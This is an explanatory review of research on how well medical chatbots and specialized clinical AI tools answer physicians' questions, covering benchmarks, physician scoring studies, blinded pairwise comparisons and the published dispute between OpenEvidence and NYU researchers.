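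Models generally did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine, and worse in dentistry and oral surgery, pediatric surgery, and allergy and immunology. Yan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains less about the rarer specialties, which is plausible, but the scores could be low for other reasons. The rubric comes from what one physician wrote online, so a model loses points for advice that is different but equally sound. The team also discarded every discussion that depended on an image, which may have removed many of the clearest cases in a field like dentistry. The test therefore probably under-represents subjects where doctors rely on what they see.

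Yan and colleagues' error analysis suggests that models misapply medical knowledge more often than they lack it. They had a language model classify the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models. Between 35% and 48% of the errors came from ignoring or failing to combine details of the patient's situation, and another 22% to 32% came from applying a guideline too broadly. The ACE inhibitor answer was the same kind of mistake. Missing or outdated knowledge accounted for at most about 8% of the errors. The analysis pooled all specialties, however, so missing facts may matter more in dentistry than in medicine as a whole.

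Letting the models search medical literature is another way to test the explanation, since a search should help a model that lacks facts. On cases from January 2026, searching raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 8.7% to 15.5%, but raised GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%. The stronger model, at least, seldom failed for lack of the facts that the search supplied.

### Cases beyond the guidelines

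The off-guideline question set in *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different result, probably because it tests knowledge that few people have. Its 639 questions come from case reports, articles that describe one or a few unusual patients. The team interviewed ten physicians and learned that surgeons, internists and oncologists often turn to such reports when the guidelines don't cover a case.

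Building the set took several steps:

1. The team chose reports published after 2022 that few later articles had cited, on the reasoning that their lessons had not yet reached the guidelines.
2. GPT-5.2 found the main contribution of each report, such as a new use of a drug, and wrote a question that describes the patient up to that point and asks what to do next.
3. Another model, Claude, changed details such as the patient's age or added an unrelated illness, so that the question no longer matched the report exactly.
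4. Eight physicians rated the questions and answers from 1 to 5, and the team kept those rated 4 or 5.

GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of all questions correctly without help, but got 4 of 17 right in neurology (23.5%) and 16 of 32 in orthopedics (50.0%). The 95% confidence interval for neurology is about 10% to 47%, so the model is probably weaker on these questions, even though there are few of them. The interval for orthopedics is 34% to 66%, which includes the model's overall score. But all nine models tested did worse in both fields than overall, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

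The reference answers could also be flawed. The eight physicians who approved the questions were internists and pediatricians, so the neurology and orthopedics questions were outside their fields. A neurologist might have rejected some answers or pointed out a second, equally good treatment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have more than one acceptable answer.

Lee and colleagues also tested the models with help from a search, which makes it possible to separate missing knowledge from failed retrieval. They ran GPT-5.2 in three ways:

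| What GPT-5.2 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 56.0% |
| The question and the five case reports that a search program ranked highest | 82.2% |
| The question and the report it came from | 89.8% |

GPT-5.2 lost 44 percentage points when it answered without a search. Searching recovered about 26 of them, on questions where the model lacked the knowledge but could use it once it had the text. Another 8 points or so were lost because the search didn't find the right report, which was among the top five results for 82.9% of questions. About 10 points were lost even when the model had the source report. In many of these errors, GPT-5.2 recommended more than the reference answer did, for example by adding later steps of the treatment. A doctor might not consider all of those answers wrong.

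Searching probably helps more here than it would in a clinic, because every question came from a report in the collection that the program searched. That meant a matching document always existed, which may not be true for a doctor with an unusual patient.

### Studies the chatbots don't find

A chatbot's search can fail even on ordinary clinical questions. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* using 20 reviews from Cochrane, whose researchers search for all the trials on a question and select those that meet criteria fixed in advance. The reviews dated from mid-2026, too recent to be in the models' training data. The team turned each review into a plain question, such as whether weight-loss medicines improve the health of people with high blood pressure, and asked three chatbots with web search to find and list individual studies. They asked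 each chatbot each question 12 times, posing four times each as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, for 720 answers in all.

An average answer included 39.2% of the studies in the Cochrane review. The chatbots differed widely:

| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Cochrane studies found in one answer | Cochrane studies found across all its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 63.1% | 68.6% |
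| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% | 26.9% |

Much of the difference comes from how many studies each chatbot listed. The reviews included about 22 studies on average, so a list of four could cover less than a fifth of them even if every choice were right. Gemini's choices were in fact the most accurate, as 69.0% of the studies it cited were in the Cochrane review, compared with 64.6% for ChatGPT and 52.3% for Claude. The user's stated role mattered less, as users who said they were clinicians got 38.6% of the studies and those who said they were researchers got 42.8%.

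Asking again finds more studies, since the lists vary from one answer to the next. Together, the 720 answers contained 74.2% of the Cochrane studies, but the other 114 never appeared. The missed studies tended to be small, with a median of 97 participants against 195 for those the chatbots found. A study's odds of being found rose by 50% with each doubling in size, after allowing for its age, its citation count and whether it was free to read.

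A list with 39.2% of the studies can still lead to the right answer, because large trials carry the most weight when researchers pool results and leaving out small ones may change the conclusion little. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the chatbots' conclusions were right. They also told the chatbots not to use reviews, although a doctor with an ordinary question would often do best to read the Cochrane review. The result therefore measures how completely a chatbot gathers evidence, and a doctor who sees 12 references can't assume the list is complete.

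Invented references are now a smaller problem than missing ones. Liu and colleagues found 23 citations, all from Claude, that matched no real publication, among thousands of genuine ones. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. It did not test whether the references supported the answers' claims or how many relevant studies were missing.

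The preference for large trials probably affects some subjects much more than others. Statins have been tested in trials with thousands of patients, and a chatbot that finds the biggest few will have most of the evidence. For a rare disease or an operation on newborns, small studies may be all that exist. A model's training data is also likely to include little about these subjects, and a set of 500 questions may not cover them at all.

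## Studies in which physicians score answers one at a time

In the most common design, physicians write questions from their own work, a researcher puts them to a chatbot, and physicians score each answer on a scale. This design doesn't require an existing question set with an answer key. Physicians who read a whole reply can also explain what is wrong with it.

### Doctors' own questions

Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*, ran an early study of this kind at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, within months of ChatGPT's release. Thirty-three physicians from 17 specialties wrote 180 questions in their own fields. They chose questions with clear, uncontroversial answers in guidelines and labeled each one easy, medium or hard. About half had yes-or-no or right-or-wrong answers, and the rest called for a description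 or a list. One researcher typed them into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the physician who had written a question scored the answer on two scales:

- **Accuracy**, from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct), where 5 means nearly all correct.
- **Completeness**, from 1 (incomplete) to 3 (comprehensive).

Two senior authors wrote and scored another 104 questions themselves:

| Questions | Written and scored by | Median accuracy | Mean accuracy |
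|---|---|---|---|
| 180 in the physicians' own specialties | 33 physicians | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 44 on melanoma and immunotherapy | Two senior authors | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 60 on ten common conditions | Two senior authors | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| All 284 | – | 5.5 | 4.8 |

The overall median in the paper's summary is 5.5, but the two authors' questions raised it. The median for the 33 physicians alone was 5.0.

In every row the mean is lower than the median. The median is the score of the middle answer, so it stays the same whether the worst answers score 4 or 1, but the mean falls. Of the 180 answers in the first row, 71 scored 6 and 33 scored 5, but 36 scored only 1 or 2. Without those 36, the mean would have been about 5.1 instead of 4.4. Goodman and colleagues attribute the gap between mean and median to answers that were "spectacularly and surprisingly wrong", which are the ones that matter most to a doctor.

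The researchers asked the chatbot 34 of the 36 worst-scoring questions again eight to 17 days later. Scores rose for 26 questions, stayed the same for seven and fell for one, and the mean rose from 1.6 to 3.9. One question asked how long a patient should take two anti-clotting drugs after a stroke caused by a narrowed brain artery. On January 9 the chatbot recommended at least a year, which scored 1. On January 20 it gave 90 days as the usual recommendation, which scored 6.

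Goodman and colleagues suggest that updates and user feedback had improved the chatbot. Much of the rise in scores would probably have occurred without any update, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and questions chosen for a very bad first answer will tend to get a better second one. To measure improvement, the researchers would have had to repeat the questions with good first answers too and count how many got worse. They did put all 44 melanoma and immunotherapy questions to GPT-4, regardless of the first score, and the mean rose from 5.2 to 5.7, which is better evidence of progress.

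Answers scored a mean of 4.6 on questions the physicians had labeled easy, 4.3 on medium ones and 4.2 on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with about 60 questions at each level, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

### Consensus and possible harm

A single accuracy score does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. For *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Google researchers asked clinicians to judge several qualities separately. They had a general model (Flan-PaLM), a version trained further on examples by clinicians (Med-PaLM), and clinicians answer 140 health questions that members of the public ask. Nine other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing the source, with one rater per answer.

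| Clinicians' judgment | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |

Med-PaLM looks equal to the clinicians on the first two rows, but the third row shows that its answers contained incorrect or inappropriate content about 13 times as often. Only 7.4% of Med-PaLM's answers failed to match the consensus, so at least 11% matched it overall but still included such content. The paper suggests that Med-PaLM learned to write longer answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes.

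The harm figures are the least certain. Raters had to imagine someone acting on the answer and estimate how badly that person might be hurt, on a scale from no harm to death. The scale was designed for incidents in patient care, where investigators know much more about the circumstances. Raters also judged only about eight of 140 answers potentially harmful for Med-PaLM, and about the same number for the clinicians, so the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

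### A certified chatbot

More recent studies apply the same method to tools built for doctors. Prof. Valmed is the first chatbot for medical information to carry the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to European Union rules. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, tested it on 130 questions that neurologists had written from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. The team asked each question four times, and two raters sorted the answers into four groups, with a third rater settling disagreements:

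- **Correct:** the recommendation is right, even if the reasoning has minor errors.
- **Inaccurate:** the answer is partly incomplete or has a small error that could mislead.
- **Wrong:** the answer misses the question, or is incorrect, very incomplete or potentially dangerous.
- **Refused:** the chatbot declines to answer.

When each question counts once, under its most common rating, Prof. Valmed got 99 correct (76.2%), 19 inaccurate (14.6%) and 9 wrong (6.9%). It refused to answer the other three (2.3%), all about diagnosing brain death. The researchers think the refusals may be a deliberate safety feature. The chatbot did about equally well on factual questions and patient cases.

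Members of the same group had already tested other tools on these questions. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) found that OpenEvidence answered 82% correctly. They also tested three versions of Perplexity, a general-purpose search assistant, first searching the whole web and then only two neurology websites. The restriction raised the weakest version's score from 60% to 78% and the strongest version's from 81% to 89%. The strongest version, when restricted to the two websites, was the only one of 16 set-ups to do significantly better than Prof. Valmed.

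The 89% probably overstates what a neurologist could expect. The two websites belong to the academy and its journals, which publish the guidelines behind the questions, so limiting the search to them directed it to the source of the answer key. The comparison with OpenEvidence is also inconclusive, because with 130 questions the 95% confidence interval for Prof. Valmed's 76.2% runs from about 68% to 83%. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found no large difference between the three tools.

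Certification therefore does not appear to lead to better answers. Kirschner and colleagues note that it may even slow improvement, since a significant change to the model can require a new assessment. The methods and results of the certification tests were not public when Kirschner and colleagues wrote, so those tests can't be used to check whether certified models answer better.

### Chatbots against doctors

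A score of 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how doctors would do on the same questions. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, made that comparison in Kenya. Nurses in three counties wrote thousands of short cases from their work, and the researchers sampled 507. Fifty-one Kenyan medical graduates, more than half with under a year's experience, wrote answers by hand, typically taking 10 to 15 minutes on each. Five models answered the same cases in July and August 2025. Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs and without being told the source, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including these:

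| Quality (5 is best) | Doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| No critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| No unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The models scored far higher than the doctors on most qualities, but they had different tasks. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines. They asked the doctors to reply as if advising a frontline nurse, and a doctor writing to a trained nurse can reasonably leave out a lot. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers have more room for warnings and alternative diagnoses, which helps to explain the gap in omissions. The raters may also have recognized the models'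 answers by their length.

Length explains the gap in knowledge less well, since a short answer can still be right. The researchers discarded 231 poor or incomplete handwritten answers before drawing the sample, which should have helped the doctors. The models' answers probably did draw on more medical knowledge than these mostly junior doctors could recall in a quarter of an hour. Limiting the models' answers to 100 words would have shown how much of their lead remains when the advice is short enough to read between patients.

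Doctors did much better in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of 70 answers physicians gave to real queries about drug treatment with 70 from ChatGPT. Three evaluators with different levels of expertise preferred the physician's answer in 97% to 100% of cases. They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers and 6% to 17% of the physicians'. The expert found errors in 12 of the physicians' answers, and the beginner found them in four. The two studies used different models, questions and doctors, so neither shows whether doctors or chatbots are better in general.

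### The errors that experts name

The reason for a low score is often more useful than the score. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) asked nine physicians to record why answers failed. The 50 questions were doctors' requests for evidence to guide a decision, or were modeled on such requests. One was whether patients with lung cancer live longer on one targeted drug than on others. ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered from their training alone, OpenEvidence searched the literature, and ChatRWD ran a new analysis of the health records of 63 million patients.

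By majority vote, the reviewers judged only 2% to 10% of the general-purpose models' answers both relevant and supported by evidence, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence and 58% for ChatRWD. The general-purpose models failed mainly because of their citations. Among answers that were at least partly relevant, reviewers found invented or irrelevant references in 41% of ChatGPT's, 79% of Claude's and 80% of Gemini's. An answer without a genuine, relevant study counted as unsupported even if its advice was sound, so the low scores mostly reflect the models' inability to cite studies from memory.

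The ranking of the two specialized tools may not be reliable. Many of the researchers work for the company that makes ChatRWD, the reviewers knew which system had written each answer, and the team chose only questions that ChatRWD could in principle answer. This choice excluded questions about doses, which doctors often ask. ChatRWD's lead also came from questions that nobody had studied before. On the 27 questions with published research, reviewers considered 48% of OpenEvidence's answers good enough to justify or change their practice, compared with 37% of ChatRWD's.

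Across these studies, experts describe five main kinds of error:

- **A wrong fact.** ChatGPT placed a melanoma 1.2 mm deep in stage IA, when it belongs in stage IB. The physician in Goodman and colleagues' study gave the answer a 1.
- **An omission.** Asked which antibiotics can be taken by mouth for MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, the chatbot left out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one of the most important. It also listed drugs that do not come in an oral form.
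- **An outdated guideline.** The model repeats advice that was standard when its training text was written but that experts have since revised.
- **A false citation.** The model combines a plausible author, journal and title into a paper that does not exist, or cites a real paper that does not support the point.
- **The wrong patient group.** The evidence is genuine but comes from other patients, such as people with ulcerative colitis when the question was about Crohn's disease.

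False citations are the easiest errors to catch because a doctor can look up the reference. They have also become rare in tools that search the literature. Omissions are much harder to notice because nothing in the text looks wrong.

These studies are poorly suited to detecting answers based on outdated guidelines. Goodman and colleagues asked for questions whose answers had not changed since the beginning of 2021, so that the chatbot's training data would cover them. The Med-PaLM researchers warned that a model can reflect a past consensus but did not often see this. Raters may also miss the error if they learned the same outdated guideline.

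### Weaknesses of the design

When physicians grade answers to questions they wrote, each score partly measures agreement with one person. In Goodman and colleagues' study, the two senior authors gave answers about common conditions a mean score of 5.7, while the 33 physicians gave answers in their own specialties a mean of 4.4. Common conditions may be easier for a chatbot, or the two authors may have chosen easier questions or graded more generously. The study's design can't separate these explanations. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies and found that 64.5% relied on subjective judgment to define a successful answer.

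The choice of questions can change the result. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas*, ChatGPT correctly answered 78.3% of guideline-based questions about these tumors of the pituitary gland, but only 47.4% of those from a question bank. Researchers can reduce the influence of any one physician by choosing raters who had no part in writing the questions, as in *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, which had five raters.

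Many raters also know which answers come from a chatbot, or which chatbot wrote them, and their opinion of it can affect the score. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* reviewed 24 studies. Six clearly hid the source in full, four hid it in part, and the other 14 did not hide it or did not report whether they had. The mpox researchers replaced the chatbots' names with codes but still could not rule out that raters recognized a chatbot from its style or the way it presented its sources.

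Another problem is that scores cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to show that one chatbot is better than another. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, raters who did not know the source of the answers gave three chatbots mean accuracy scores of 3.69, 3.76 and 3.84 out of 4. High scores can also coexist with serious faults. In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, a study of questions about rectal prolapse, the median accuracy was 5 out of 5, and at least three-quarters of the 75 answers received that score. Yet raters found a critical omission in 6 of the 50 answers they checked for one. Five of the six came from DeepSeek, a difference between chatbots that the median accuracy did not show.

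Completeness scores can also differ more between chatbots than safety scores do. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, ten rheumatologists rated four chatbots' advice on pregnancy and contraception for women with rheumatic diseases. Mean safety scores ranged from 4.12 to 4.38 out of 5, and mean completeness scores from 3.46 to 4.24.

Finally, the models often change before the results appear. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the time between the release of the newest model named in a medical study and the study's publication grew from about four months to about 18 between 2023 and 2026. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found a similar delay across 1,845 publications, with a median model age of 474 days. *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness,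 and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google*, on questions about gynecologic cancer, came out in September 2026, more than three years after GPT-4. In that study 69% of GPT-4's answers received the top accuracy score, but this result is of little use to a doctor choosing a chatbot now.

Even a recent score may not apply to the current model, because a model can change over time while keeping its name, as Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) note in *Authors’ Reply*. In Huo and colleagues' review, only one of the 137 studies fully described the version it tested. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a reporting standard called CHART now stresses that researchers should identify the exact model, describe how they questioned it and archive its answers. Other physicians could then score the archived answers again.

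## Blinded comparisons on clinicians' own questions

Scores given one at a time depend on how strict the rater is, and they tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Some researchers therefore show physicians two answers to the same question, without saying who or what wrote them, and ask which is better. A strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice, and a physician can still prefer one of two answers that would both earn a 5.

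Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, trace the idea to L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they score one. They tested it with documents that a model wrote for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys both scored documents against rubrics and chose between pairs. The choices matched the intended order more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the scores (1 is a perfect match), and took less than half the time.

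This evidence is encouraging but indirect for medicine. The team created the quality differences by changing the model's instructions, so the results don't show whether a rater would notice a wrong dose in a well-written answer. A single choice put the better document first only 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores, so the method needs many choices to work well.

### Questions from 357 clinicians

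In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where clinicians type in their own questions and two unnamed models, picked at random, answer side by side. The clinician then chooses A, B, a tie or neither, and can add a written reason. Users prove that they are clinicians by logging in through Doximity, a professional network that most American doctors belong to, or by giving their national provider number. Between March and November 1, 2025, 357 clinicians made 1,571 choices among 12 models. In about 20% of cases, the clinician continued the conversation before choosing. Most of the clinicians were physicians, and 62% had held a license for at least five years.

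A language model sorted the questions by purpose. About a third asked for medical knowledge or evidence, the kind of factual recall that MedQA tests. One asked whether doctors routinely use stents inside the skull to treat strokes. Another third asked about treatments and guidelines, and about a fifth described a case and asked for a diagnosis or the next step. The rest included requests to explain a disease to a patient, draft a template for notes, and write an appeal against an insurer's refusal to pay for a heart failure drug. An earlier account, Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), put the share of knowledge questions at 38%.

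These proportions roughly match OpenEvidence's logs, where treatment also made up about a third of physicians' questions. The two teams used different categories, but the similarity between two separate platforms makes the pattern more likely to be real.

MedArena's questions may be less natural than those in the logs. Several published examples read like exam questions, including one that begins "Your patient received tenecteplase" (a clot-dissolving drug) and asks how closely to monitor the patient. Clinicians who visit a website for comparing chatbots may test them with questions they can already answer. Such questions would be less typical of practice, but the clinicians would be better able to judge the answers.

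Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 choices, or 9.7% of the total. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth concerned references and up-to-date guidelines. The paper's abstract ranks clarity of presentation above accuracy, but its results section ranks accuracy second.

These comparisons don't establish that clinicians care more about detail than about accuracy, because accuracy can't decide between two correct answers. When an answer was plainly wrong, some clinicians said so. One recognized an image as a neurofibrillary tangle, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and faulted a model for describing a different structure. In two of the five published comments about accuracy, the clinician wrote that both models were wrong.

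### From choices to a ranking

To rank the models, Wu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating, R. The chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the usual 400-point scale, the formula is:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 110 points, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−110/400)), or about 65%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. A program searches for the ratings that make the clinicians' actual choices most likely.

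The leaderboard has almost exactly this gap between GPT-4o, at 1103, and o3-mini, at 992. The gap at the top is much smaller. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, at 1128, has a 54% chance of beating GPT-4o, and the difference is not statistically significant. The published ratings are inconsistent. The paper gives three different ratings for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and the leaderboard omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the text places second. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

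Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether some models were winning because of their style. The answers that clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. They added five features of each answer to the formula: its length, headers, lists, bold text and whether it had citations. The chance of winning then depends on the gap in ratings plus the weighted difference in each feature. They estimated the ratings and weights together, so a model that wins only because it uses more bold text should lose its advantage.

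Clinicians tended to vote for answers with bold text, which had a weight of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.01), and against answers with lists, which had a weight of −0.40. Length, headers and citations had no significant effect once the formula included the other features. The ratings before and after the adjustment for style had a correlation of 0.96, and the team concluded that style doesn't drive the ranking.

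The models stayed in much the same order after the adjustment, but some of the gaps shrank. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 257 points to 161, which lowers its expected win rate from 81% to 72%, so style explains over a third of that lead. The finding on length is also uncertain. Its weight could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.32, and long answers may contain more bold text, in which case the formula can assign the effect of one to the other. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that the effects of length, formatting and language overlapped in about 137,000 votes on a French website for comparing chatbots. Bold text was again one of the most stable predictors of a win.

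### OpenEvidence against three general-purpose models

MedArena left out specialized clinical tools because they offered no way for its software to send them questions. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They named their dataset Real-POCQi, for "real-world point-of-care queries". The study worked as follows:

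1. OpenEvidence sampled 3,600 questions that American physicians had asked it between June 7 and 14, 2026, 100 from each of 36 specialties. Half included information about a patient. The sample excluded follow-up questions and tasks such as translation, and a model slightly reworded each question to protect privacy.
2. All four systems answered the questions, and the general-purpose models could search the web.
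3. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 completed the evaluation. Each received questions from their own specialty.
4. For each question, the physician saw two answers in identical formatting and compared them on five dimensions. The scale ran from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better".
5. Two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text. The other third also saw the citations, which could have given away the source.

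The result was 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions in 30 specialties. Typical questions were whether fluconazole pills are safe in pregnancy and how soon after giving birth a woman with prediabetes should repeat a blood sugar test.

The main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost in 14.7%, a win difference of 30.3 percentage points. The other 40.3% were ties. OpenEvidence therefore won fewer than half of all comparisons but about 75% of those that had a winner, so the same result can sound weaker or stronger depending on which figure is reported.

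For the main analysis, the team averaged each system's win differences against its three rivals, using only the physicians who saw the text without citations:

| Question to the physician | OpenEvidence | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: which is more factually accurate? | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility: which is more useful for good care? | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
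| Source quality: which has more authoritative sources? | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability: which is easier to verify? | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness: which answers the question more fully? | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

Each row adds up to about zero because a win for one system counts as a loss for another. A score near zero means only that a system did about as well as the average of these four, which could all be good or all be bad.

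OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8 points), but many of the preferences behind it were mild. When the team counted only "much better" ratings as wins, the lead fell to 9.6 points.

### Longer answers and familiar ones

Physicians tended to judge an answer more accurate when it was the longer of the two. These accuracy win differences combine the physicians who saw citations with those who did not:

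| System | When its answer was longer | When its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 35.9 | 17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | −23.2 |

Length probably explains much of GPT-5.5's last place. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and when it was longer, physicians rated its accuracy about average. On completeness, its win difference was −41.4 when shorter and 29.2 when longer.

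The table does not show how much length alone matters, because the opponents also differ. The longer answer was often compared with one from GPT-5.5, which lost to every other system. A longer answer may also be better because it has room for an exception or a warning. But physicians judged completeness in a separate question, and extra length doesn't make a statement more factually accurate.

OpenEvidence still had a clear lead when its answer was shorter, so length can't account for the whole lead. Familiarity may also have contributed, because about half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and may have liked its usual way of answering even with its name hidden. Its accuracy win difference was 33.8 points among physicians with accounts and 22.6 among those without. This 11-point gap is uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Even if familiarity caused the whole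 gap, most of the lead would remain.

### OpenEvidence's part in the study

The questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may take certain kinds of question to a specialized tool, presumably those they expect it to answer well. They also cite a second test on 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence led there on all five dimensions, but its accuracy win difference was smaller, at 14.1 points (confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3). This suggests that using questions from its own platform gave OpenEvidence an advantage of perhaps 10 points, although the samples are too small to be sure.

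The company also helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. The authors reply that none of them is affiliated with OpenEvidence and that they decided on the analysis in advance. The statistician who ran the analysis didn't know which system was which. The authors have also released the questions, answers and ratings.

These are good safeguards against bias in the analysis, but they can't correct bias from how the company selected the questions and recruited the physicians. Only 1.2% of the physicians who received the email completed the evaluation (1.6% of OpenEvidence's users and 1.0% of the others). People who agree to rate chatbots for an AI company probably like such tools more than most doctors do. Blinding prevents them from favoring OpenEvidence by name, but they may still prefer the kind of answer it writes.

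The general-purpose models also received the questions with few instructions about how to answer a physician, whereas OpenEvidence has tuned its tool to do so. Feng and colleagues say the results show what a clinician would find in an ordinary chat window, and that better instructions might improve the other models. A hospital that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model therefore can't assume the model will lose to OpenEvidence by the same margin. OpenEvidence has also changed. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, describes three new models the company introduced in September.

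### The study that found the opposite

In June 2026, just before Feng and colleagues collected their ratings, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which general-purpose models outperformed specialized clinical tools. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health, compared the specialized tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the results of the study's three tests. On 500 MedQA questions, OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and the general-purpose models scored 90.2% to 97.4%. On 500 HealthBench items, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 out of 100 and the general-purpose models scored 77 to 88.

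The third test is the closest to Real-POCQi. It used 100 questions that physicians had asked a language model at work. Twelve physicians scored the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians scored each answer. The general-purpose models again did better than the specialized tools, which scored about the same as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

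*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for the study to be retracted and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The company said they had asked for access to its model for a competing product and it had refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had made the disclosures the journal required.

OpenEvidence also objected that general-purpose models had seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions in training. The concern is reasonable, and the journal's reviewers shared it. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* notes that the authors added the test on real questions after the reviewers objected to relying on the other two. But prior exposure doesn't explain the result on the real questions, because the authors had not published them. OpenEvidence itself still advertises MedQA scores, and the perfect score in Bruce's headline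 is on MedQA.

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons why the two studies differ. The earlier study took its questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while the newer one took them from OpenEvidence. The earlier study had 12 physicians from one institution, who were not known to be matched to questions in their specialties. The newer one had 149 physicians from 36 states. The 12 physicians also scored each answer separately on a four-point scale instead of choosing between two answers.

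The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench and reached opposite results there too. On HealthBench, the studies differed mainly in grading. Vishwanath and colleagues had language models score the answers against HealthBench's rubrics, while Feng and colleagues had physicians compare them. The rubrics are a more likely cause than the use of automated judges, since Feng and colleagues' automated judges, which chose between pairs of answers, also generally put OpenEvidence first. OpenEvidence complained that one of its answers lost 20% under a HealthBench rubric for lacking a particular email header, which few physicians would mind.

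The evidence on physicians' own questions can't separate the effect of the questions' source from the effects of the raters or the scoring method. Researchers could separate these effects by scoring the public Real-POCQi answers with the earlier study's method. The reverse test would require Vishwanath and colleagues to release their 100 questions.

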